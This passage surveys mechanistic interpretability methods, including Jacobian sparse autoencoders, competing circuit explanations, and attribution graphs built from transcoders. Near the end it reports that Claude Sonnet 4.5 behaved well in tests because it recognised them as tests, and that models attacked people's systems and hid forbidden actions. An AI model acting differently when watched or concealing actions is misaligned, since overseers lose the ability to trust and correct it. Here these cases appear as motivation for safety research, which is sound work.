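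The method did better on small networks that sort pictures into ten classes of animals and vehicles. One of them kept its accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the original with 25 links between each pair of layers. The basis also isolated a single direction per layer that separates animals from vehicles, while the principal components spread this distinction over several. The label "animal or vehicle" explained only 54 per cent of the variation along the direction. To test whether the remaining variation had another function, the researchers set the coordinate of every picture to the average for its true label, and accuracy rose from 47.6 to 54.6 per cent. This supports the interpretation, because giving the network part of the answer should help only if later layers use that coordinate as expected.

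The method mostly failed on language models. In GPT-2 Small, Bushnaq and colleagues could remove 80 to 95 per cent of the links in either basis before the loss rose by 0.1, which they consider a large rise. The new basis was only slightly sparser, and its links through attention and the MLPs were still too dense to follow. They could interpret the first four directions in a typical layer, which track a token's position in the text, but could make little sense of most of the others. In a much smaller model trained on children's stories, the new basis was consistently sparser than the principal components, but they doubt that an improvement of that size would make GPT-2 readable. They suspect that the method is wrong to assume that language models have no more features than dimensions. This fits the superposition hypothesis, although the method may also have failed because singular vectors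 are a poor choice of basis.

### Jacobian sparse autoencoders

Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, keep the criterion and give up the limit on the number of coordinates. Ordinary sparse autoencoders make each vector sparse, but nothing in their training makes the links between two dictionaries sparse. The new method trains both at once on one MLP:

1. Train one TopK autoencoder on the MLP's input x and another on its output y, with k latents active in each.
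2. Rewrite the MLP as a function from the first set of latents to the second. It decodes the input latents, applies the real MLP, and encodes the result.
3. Compute the Jacobian J of this function and add the sizes of its entries to the loss:

L = |x − x̂|² + |y − ŷ|² + (λ/k²) Σ |J_ij|.

The last term penalises every link, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With 32,000 latents on each side and 1,000 tokens at a time, the Jacobians would have about a trillion entries. But only the active latents matter, which leaves 1,024 entries per token when k = 32. Farnik and colleagues derived a formula that computes these entries with three matrix multiplications. Training the pair takes about twice as long as training one ordinary autoencoder.

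They tested the method on Pythia models with 70 to 410 million parameters. At a well-chosen λ, the Jacobian had far fewer large entries than with ordinary autoencoders. The reconstructions were only slightly worse, and the latents scored about as well on automatic tests of how easy they were to describe. A larger λ spoiled the reconstructions, almost entirely on the output side.

They also repeated the procedure on models with random weights. The Jacobians were sparser in trained models, and the new penalty increased their sparsity more there. This comparison is better evidence than sparsity alone because it shows that the sparse links depend partly on what the model has learned.

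A Jacobian describes only small changes, so it could miss a link that appears only when a latent changes a lot. Farnik and colleagues checked this by subtracting 1 from active input latents, whose median value was 2.5. In 97.7 per cent of pairs, the Jacobian almost exactly predicted the size of the change in the output latent. They conclude that the MLP is mostly linear in these coordinates.

Because the check changes only one latent at a time, it is weaker evidence for linearity than it seems. The product ab, for example, is linear in a when b is fixed and linear in b when a is fixed. But its slope in a is b, so the link from a is absent when b is 0 and strong when b is 1. The detector for "A followed by B" in Erramilli's compiled transformer was a product of this kind. A sparse list of links for each token could therefore omit the rule that determines which links are present, as the exact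 matrices for single prompts did.

Each pair of autoencoders also covers only one MLP. The output latents of one pair are not the input latents of the next, and the method leaves out attention, so it does not yet produce a description that composes across layers. Farnik and colleagues could generally make sense of the most strongly linked pairs of latents they examined, but they consider the proper interpretation of such pairs an unsolved problem. Transcoders replace the MLP's hidden layer with a sparse one instead of making the links across it sparse.

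### Several explanations of one network

More than one explanation can pass even a strict test. The XOR network has hidden neurons h1 = ReLU(x + y) and h2 = ReLU(x + y − 1) and the output h1 − 2h2, which we count as 1 if it is above 0.5 and as 0 otherwise. According to one explanation, h1 represents OR (at least one input is 1), h2 represents AND (both are 1), and the output step computes "OR but not AND". Every swap of one neuron's value between two of the four inputs is consistent with this explanation. For example, replacing h2 in the run on (0,1) with its value from the run on (1,1) gives the hidden vector (1,1) and the output −1. This counts as 0, as it should when OR and AND are both true.

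Another explanation is that the hidden layer already holds the final answer along the direction (1, −2), and the output step only copies it. Every swap along this direction also confirms this explanation, because the output is the dot product of the hidden vector with (1, −2). Both explanations have an interchange accuracy of 100 per cent. Restricting the maps to rotations rules out neither, because the first explanation uses the neurons' own axes and the second uses a rotation of them.

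*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Maniu and colleagues, 2025) shows that this problem affects the field's two main strategies. Researchers who use DAS start with an algorithm and search for its place in the network, while others first isolate a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then interpret it. Neither strategy gives a unique result. Several incompatible circuits can fit one small network, a circuit can match several algorithms, and an algorithm can match several circuits.

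Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, recommend looking for interventions on which competing explanations disagree. For XOR, one such intervention is setting the hidden vector to (3,1). The network then outputs 3 − 2 = 1, while the first explanation predicts 0 because OR and AND are both true. But no input produces (3,1), so it is unclear how much this wrong prediction should count against the explanation. The second explanation passes this test because it doesn't cover how the layer computed XOR. The neurons' axes are the better choice for that step, since ReLU acts on them.

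Two explanations might also be the same one in different words. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, call two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. The two accounts of XOR are not equivalent by this definition. A network whose hidden layer held only the final answer would implement the second but not the first, because it would have no separate places for OR and AND.

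Sun and Toneva use the definition to test whether two networks share an interpretation, without specifying that interpretation. They make variants of each network by altering components that play no part in the behaviour. They then check whether a network's activation vectors are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other network. Two sets of vectors are close if a linear map can turn one into the other. If the two networks work in the same way, each should be closer about half the time, which gives a score of 1, while the score is 0 if the variant is always closer.

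They built 600 transformers that check whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once, using six known procedures. Four sort the list, and two look for duplicates by counting. Networks that used the same procedure scored high with one another. Networks that used different sorting procedures averaged 0.43 with one another, but only 0.01 with the counting networks. For sentences like the one about Mary and John, the average scores were 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, and 0.13 between the two. Earlier circuit analyses also found that the two families solve this task differently. A score like this could let researchers study a small model in place of a large one.

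To make variants of a language model, Sun and Toneva had to know which components belong to the circuit, and they took this from earlier work. Their measure of closeness also ignores any difference that a linear map can undo, so it favors linear coordinates, as DAS does. Because the method compares networks, it cannot be used to choose between two explanations of the same network.

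## Circuit tracing: following features from layer to layer

Jacobian sparse autoencoders describe one MLP at a time, so their links don't form a path through the whole network. Circuit tracing is the most developed attempt to find such paths. It replaces all of a language model's MLPs with a sparse substitute, then follows the substitute's features from the words of a prompt to the predicted next word. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at Anthropic applied this method to a small 18-layer model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

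### A sparse substitute for the MLPs

A transcoder is a network with one wide hidden layer, trained to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input while keeping most of its hidden units, called features, at zero. A sparse autoencoder only has to reconstruct its input, but a transcoder has to reproduce the MLP's computation. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) reports that transcoders for models with up to 1.4 billion parameters did at least as well as sparse autoencoders on sparsity, faithfulness and readability.

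The main advantage of transcoders is that they simplify the links between layers. In a real MLP, the effect of one incoming feature depends on which neurons the rest of the vector has activated. A transcoder feature's influence on a feature in a later layer is its activation on the current input multiplied by a fixed weight. This weight is the dot product of the direction the first feature writes and the direction the second reads, so it is the same for every input. Influences between different tokens also depend on attention.

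Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer, but it can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and of every later one:

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ) x(ℓ)),
ŷ(ℓ) = Σ W_dec(k→ℓ) a(k), for k from 1 to ℓ.

Here x(ℓ) is the stream vector at layer ℓ, a(ℓ) is the list of feature activations, and ŷ(ℓ) is the estimate of the MLP's output. Training minimises the squared errors of all layers together, plus a sparsity penalty of

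λ Σ tanh(c · |W_dec,i| · a_i).

Because tanh levels off, the penalty hardly grows once a feature is clearly active. It therefore approximates a count of active features more closely than the L1 penalty does, and puts less pressure on strong features to shrink.

Features that span several layers make the paths shorter, because successive MLPs often amplify the same thing. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders with one set of features per layer gave a path of length seven with only Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder reduced this path to features in layer 1.

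One way to test the substitute is to replace every MLP with it and check whether the model still makes the same predictions. With the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, which has 10 million features, the most likely next token matched the original's on about 50 per cent of test prompts. These prompts were deliberately hard, limited to ones the original model got right with less than 80 per cent confidence. The match would probably be closer on ordinary text, where many tokens are almost certain. Even so, the substitute is too inaccurate to stand in for the model, and errors from early layers feed into later ones.

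### One graph for one prompt

Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct the substitute separately for each prompt:

1. They run the original model and record its attention weights and the divisors in its normalisation steps.
2. They replace the MLPs with the transcoder and hold the recorded values fixed.
3. At each layer and token, they add whatever the transcoder missed of the MLP's real output. This constant is called an error node.

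The resulting local replacement model gives exactly the original model's output for that prompt. As with Golden's frozen matrices, the match is guaranteed by construction, so it doesn't show that the steps are right. But Golden also freezes the activation functions, whereas here each feature has a threshold and can still switch on or off.

An attribution graph is a map of this corrected model. Its nodes are the token embeddings, the active features, the error nodes and the most likely output tokens. The edge from a source feature s to a target t is

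A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t),

where a_s is the activation of s. The weight w adds up all the linear routes from the directions that s writes to the direction that t reads, including routes through the frozen attention heads. The edges into a feature add up to its input before the threshold. For example:

| Source | Activation | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| First feature | 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
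| Second feature | 1.5 | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| Error node | | | 0.1 |
| Total input | | | 0.4 |

JumpReLU passes an input on unchanged if it is above the feature's cut-off and otherwise returns zero. If the cut-off is 0.35, this feature is active with a value of 0.4. Without the error node, its input would be 0.3, which is below the cut-off, and it would be off. A small unexplained contribution can therefore determine whether a feature in the graph is active.

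Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph. They take the absolute value of each edge and scale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. In the example, the shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The influence of a node along one path is the product of the shares on that path. If the target in the table supplies half of the next node's input, the first feature's influence on that node is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. With A now standing for the matrix of all these shares, the sum over paths of every length is

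B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I.

Removing the nodes with little influence on the output typically leaves a tenth of the nodes, and the smaller graph explains about 20 per cent less of the behaviour. Completeness is the share of the important nodes' inputs that comes from features and tokens rather than errors. For one prompt, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87, and one with 27 nodes scored 0.58.

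Pruned graphs often still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, which is too many to take in, so researchers group similar features by hand into "supernodes". For instance, they can group three features for different uses of the word "digital" into one supernode if all that matters for the prompt is that the word starts with D. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, but no method covered all the cases they needed.

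### How far the features are coordinates

For a single prompt, the step from one set of features to the next looks much like an ordinary change of coordinates. A linear map A becomes T⁻¹AS in new coordinates. Here the decoder takes the place of S, the frozen attention and residual connections take the place of A, and the encoder takes the place of T⁻¹. A person can then read the step as a list of named features that raise or lower other named features.

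But the encoder does not undo the decoder. There are many more features than dimensions, so different lists of activations can produce the same vector, and the error nodes hold whatever the features miss. Each feature also reads the input of an MLP, applies a threshold and writes part of an MLP's output. The links between features are linear partly because this nonlinear step happens inside the features. Adding the product ab to the coordinates a and b had a similar effect in the compiled transformer that Erramilli studied.

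The map between the layers' coordinates also changes with each prompt, because the attention weights and errors change. The part of a link that runs straight through the residual stream, without attention, is the same for every prompt, and Ameisen and colleagues call it a virtual weight. When they listed the largest virtual weights of a feature for saying the name of a game, many led to features with no clear connection to games. This is the same interference that Turner and colleagues later measured in their tiny model.

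One remedy is to multiply each virtual weight by a measure of how active the source feature is when the target is active:

E[a_s a_t] / E[a_t].

This factor is zero for two features that are never active together, so it removes the link between them, however large the weight. For the game feature, it removed many of the unrelated links. But it also removes the link when one feature reliably keeps another switched off, even though that link explains why the two are never active together.

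Graphs for single prompts are similarly limited, because by default they show only active features. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for known people and places suppress "can't answer" features. To explain why the model invents an answer, researchers need to know why the "can't answer" features were inactive. They learned this by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about the made-up "Michael Batkin".

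### From Dallas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might first identify the state as Texas and then retrieve the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a similar sentence. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced this prompt with a cross-layer transcoder of 30 million features.

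In the simplified graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Separately, features for the word "capital" activate features that make the model name a capital. Both branches feed a group of features that make the model say "Austin". The model also uses a shortcut, so the graph doesn't show pure two-step reasoning.

The graph describes the substitute model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on the original model by inhibiting groups of features, which meant setting them to negative multiples of their usual values. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the features for Texas and "say Austin" but hardly affected those for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "capital" features weakened the features for naming a capital and left the Texas features almost unchanged. Inhibiting the features for naming a capital led the model to give completions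 that weren't capitals.

They also swapped the intermediate step. They took the California features from a graph for the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas. When they inhibited the Texas features in the original prompt and activated the California ones, the model output "Sacramento". Other replacements worked too, but some that weren't US states required a stronger intervention.

As with the swap of "spider" for "ant", this result alone could mean that the new features promote the answer directly. The inhibition experiments help because the two branches respond separately. With the Dallas features inhibited, the model still names a capital, but the wrong one. If the model had memorised the sentence as a whole, inhibiting one part would be unlikely to leave the other working.

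Anyone can now repeat a version of the experiment on the Neuronpedia platform, as Lin (2025) demonstrates in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*. Inhibiting the Texas step gives "Albany" (the capital of New York), inhibiting the "capital" step gives "Texas", and adding a California feature gives "Sacramento". Lin considers this strong evidence for the circuit but not proof.

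The case was also chosen from among the method's successes. Lindsey and colleagues say that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even for those prompts they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms at work.

### How much the graphs leave out

The reconstruction errors are fairly large, and larger for the bigger model. The best transcoder for the 18-layer model had a normalised error of about 11.5 per cent with 88 active features per token. The one for Claude 3.5 Haiku had an error of 21.7 per cent with 235.

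The effect of these errors grows along a path. Ameisen and colleagues measure it with a replacement score, the share of the influence on the output that they can trace back to the prompt's tokens. The rest starts at error nodes, which have no inputs. The table gives the scores for one example graph of the 18-layer model and the average path length for a different prompt.

| Measure | Cross-layer transcoder | Per-layer transcoders |
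|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Replacement score | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Average path length | 2.3 | 3.7 |

Even with the better method, 39 per cent of the influence in this graph came from error nodes. A rough calculation suggests why the two methods differ much more on the second measure than on the first. If 20 per cent of every node's input is error, about 60 per cent (0.8^2.3) of the influence along a path of 2.3 steps is free of error. With 22 per cent error and 3.7 steps, the figure is about 40 per cent. Both figures are close to the measured scores, so the cross-layer transcoder seems to do better mainly because its paths are shorter, and much less because its error at each step is lower.

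Error nodes can also leave a behavior entirely unexplained. Ameisen and colleagues used scrambled spelling to ask Claude 3.5 Haiku for password-stealing software, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. They don't find this surprising, because the prompt is so unlike typical text.

Interventions show whether the graphs predict what the original model does. Across pairs of features, the rank correlation between the earlier feature's influence on the later one in the graph and the effect of removing the earlier feature was 0.72. In a more general test, the researchers made the same changes in the original model and the local replacement model. One layer later, the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine of about 0.8. Over further layers, the directions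 gradually became less similar, but the sizes of the effects could become completely different. The replacement model's frozen normalisation may be the cause, since normalisation in the original model keeps vectors from growing without limit.

These results bear on whether the steps compose, because a graph predicts a feature's effects reasonably well a layer or a few layers ahead but poorly many layers later. The checks on individual circuits are also more lenient than they appear, since researchers usually change whole groups of features at once and report the layer range with the largest effect. Lindsey and colleagues add that the intervention guarantees that some effects on features within that range agree with the graph, so they give most weight to changes in the model's output, such as a change to "Sacramento".

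### Why a head attends where it does

Like Golden's matrices, a graph with frozen attention doesn't show why a head attended to one token rather than another. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier word "Sally" but leaves out the interesting part, which is how the model picked that word from among the others.

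Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, repair this by splitting attention scores into pairs of features. Before softmax, a head's score for two positions is

x_qᵀ W_QK x_k, with W_QK = W_QᵀW_K,

where x_q and x_k are the stream vectors at the query and key positions. If each vector is a sum of feature directions u multiplied by activations, a and b, the score becomes

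Σ a_i b_j (u_iᵀ W_QK u_j),

plus terms for biases and errors. For example, a query feature with activation 2 and a key feature with activation 3 contribute 2 × 3 × 0.1 = 0.6 if their pair weight is 0.1. The formula is exact, but the lists are long. A hundred active features at each position give 10,000 pairs for every head and every pair of positions.

For the sentence about Aunt Sally, the largest pairs showed two stages. First, some heads that attend from first names to titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr." pass the information that the previous word was "Aunt" to the first "Sally". Other heads then attend from the second "Aunt" to "Sally", partly because "Sally" is a name and partly because it is marked as the name of an aunt or uncle. When Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the keys of the relevant heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted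 typical names for aunts.

The researchers had to edit between 3 and 10 per cent of all heads to get this effect. They suspect that when one head stops attending, others in later layers take over. When they held the remaining heads' attention fixed, they needed fewer than half as many edits. Such compensation makes any intervention harder to interpret, because a component can matter even if removing it changes little.

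A second case shows how easy it is to guess the wrong algorithm. The model answers yes when asked whether a banana is yellow and no when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues found that some heads attend to "banana" when the stated colour fits, and others when it doesn't. Replacing "yellow" with "red" on the query side of these heads changed the answer from yes to no. The same heads responded to correct and incorrect sums, such as 18 + 5 = 23 and 18 + 6 = 23. There was no clear evidence that the model recalls the colour of bananas and compares it with the colour in the question.

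The model's weights alone support part of this result, without the feature dictionary or any feature labels. The eigenvalues of W_QK are the factors by which it scales the directions it does not turn, and they stay the same when the stream is rotated. They tend to be positive for heads that detect a match and negative for heads that detect a mismatch.

The repair is difficult with transcoders because information can pass between two features several layers apart through any sequence of heads, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with the distance. To avoid this, Kamath and colleagues use sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer and connect only neighbouring layers. The attention part of each link is then easy to split by head, but the links through MLPs are no longer linear, which was the main reason for using transcoders. The method also doesn't automatically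 explain why a head didn't attend to other tokens, and error nodes still hide some steps. For example, on a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the researchers showed that heads attend to the answer with a "correct answer" feature, but they couldn't fully trace how the model assigns that feature to an answer.

### The right output by the wrong steps

A transcoder is trained to match the outputs of the part of the network it replaces, so even one that matches them perfectly may compute them in a different way. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) compares this to sorting, where many algorithms return the same list.

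Cross-layer transcoders are especially vulnerable to this problem. Suppose a, b and c are each 0 or 1. Layer 1 computes m = ReLU(a + b − 1), which is 1 only if a and b are both 1. Layer 2 computes ReLU(m + c − 1), which is 1 only if all three inputs are 1. Because all three are already in the stream at layer 1, a cross-layer feature there can compute ReLU(a + b + c − 2) and write it to the output of layer 2, which gives the right result for all eight inputs. Another feature can reproduce m for layer 1. A transcoder with these two features has no error and uses no more active features than one that follows the model's two steps, so the training loss does not favour either.

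The graph would show one step where the network takes two. We can reveal the difference by setting m to 0 when all three inputs are 1. The network's output then falls from 1 to 0, but the feature that reads a, b and c directly still gives 1.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, demonstrates this failure in a small logical network whose true circuit is known. The transcoders could represent deep, multi-step circuits as sums of shallow, single-step ones. Ameisen and colleagues suspected something similar in their Copenhagen example. With per-layer transcoders, features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforce each other over several layers, but the cross-layer graph doesn't show this. The shorter paths that raise the replacement score may therefore be partly a distortion.

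This objection applies less to the Dallas circuit than to most others. A bias towards fewer steps would tend to hide the Texas step, so it probably didn't create that step. The interventions also changed the output of the original model.

Addition shows a different kind of mismatch. For 36 + 59, the graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku has one path for the approximate size of the sum and another for its last digit. The second path includes a "lookup" feature that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and promotes answers ending in 5. When Ameisen and colleagues inhibited the features for the 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last place. Inhibiting the features for the 9 gave 91, although adding 6 and 6 would make the last digit 2, so they warn against reading too much into the exact digits.

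A feature cannot detect a particular sum, such as 5, in a single step, which helps to explain the lookup features. Before the threshold, its input is a number that depends on the first addend plus a number that depends on the second. The inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 therefore have the same total as the inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the feature is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be active for at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, even though their sums are 4 and 6. Any transcoder therefore needs an intermediate stage, however the model itself does the addition.

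Other researchers describe the same task with helices and rotations. A joint report on circuit tracing by a group from five organisations, with an introduction by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, compares the two accounts. The report notes that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structures because they are trained to preserve information but not shape. For example, a circle of last digits can become separate features for pairs of digits, each correct for some prompts. The report also calls attribution graphs "execution traces" rather than algorithms. A graph can show how the model adds 57 and 39, but finding the rule for adding any two numbers requires comparing many prompts.

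### What other groups found

The joint report says that many of the original findings were reproduced on small open models. By August 2025, users had generated more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia. The groups also found that error nodes were often too common for them to trace the important circuits.

A task whose mechanism is already known gives a stricter test. Earlier work on GPT-2 Small had found neurons that help it complete sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. These neurons promote years above the given one and suppress years below it. In Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features on the same model. With 79 active features, the transcoder reached 59 per cent token accuracy, which the researchers consider consistent with Anthropic's results.

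The features did concern larger numbers, but most of the features examined in detail did not compare years the way the neurons had. One promoted high years almost regardless of the starting year, so it could favour 62 even after 90. Another worked only for starting years from 6 to 14 and promoted years between about 10 and 30. The researchers selected the features using a single prompt with the year 11, and they suspect that similar features cover other ranges. If so, the transcoder split one general comparison into many local ones, much as it seems to do with addition.

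The joint report also compared many kinds of transcoder and found that cross-layer ones were generally better than per-layer ones, though not dramatically. Improving one measure did not always improve another. On GPT-2, the researchers fine-tuned a set of transcoders so that a model using them would predict text more like the original. The KL divergence between the two models' predictions, which is zero when they are identical, fell from 0.33 to 0.20. But the replacement score also fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705, meaning the graphs explained a little less.

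### Laboratories change their priorities

Results like these have made some of the field's main laboratories less willing to aim for a complete decomposition. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published by Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team in December 2025, describes the team's move from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to work on specific safety problems. The team was disappointed by the progress of ambitious work, including its own. It cites persistent approximation errors in learned dictionaries, superposition across layers, and models that compensate when researchers remove a part. Existing methods also work poorly on models that reason at length and use tools over many steps, where much of the important behaviour now occurs.

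The team's main example is a test of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's standard tests, because it often recognised that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a direction for this awareness from its activation vectors, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. Such a direction is useful even without an explanation of how the layers compute it.

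DeepMind's researchers still consider reverse engineering one of several approaches worth pursuing, but argue that it should be judged by its usefulness on practical tasks instead of by approximation error. They spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders by such measures, and concluded that they would have learned more from tasks like finding a hidden goal. Their argument also applies to the figures for circuit tracing, because researchers cannot tell from a replacement score of 0.61 which questions about the model a graph can help them answer.

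Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in a similar direction. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had long focused mainly on understanding models fully by decomposing them into readable parts. Over the past year, it had shifted to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to describing models at other levels of abstraction.

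Lindsey's reasons include the growing need for such work. Newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, and Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. Reading models' text may therefore no longer be enough to catch misbehaviour. Models have also attacked real people's systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models represented internally when they acted. These reasons show that full decomposition is too slow for the team's present needs, but they are weaker evidence about whether it is possible.

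*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises the pragmatic view, arguing that interpretability methods are resource-intensive and have to compete with simpler methods that don't examine the model's internals. If researchers judge interpretability methods only by such comparisons, the ones that survive will be those that perform best, whether or not they help anyone understand the network. The post presents this as a choice between understanding the network and improving a measured result. The test on Claude Sonnet 4.5 supports at least part of this argument, since it succeeded with very little understanding of the model.

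Cammarata objects to the method more than to the goal. He thinks researchers should study a network's own neurons instead of training a second network to extract features. Using neurons as the nodes of a graph would avoid the problem of the second network taking different steps from the original. But Ameisen and colleagues tried this as a baseline, keeping only neurons above a threshold, and both kinds of transcoder did substantially better on reconstruction and readability. That comparison dates from early 2025 and used other models and automatic descriptions, so it doesn't show how Cammarata's newer methods would compare.
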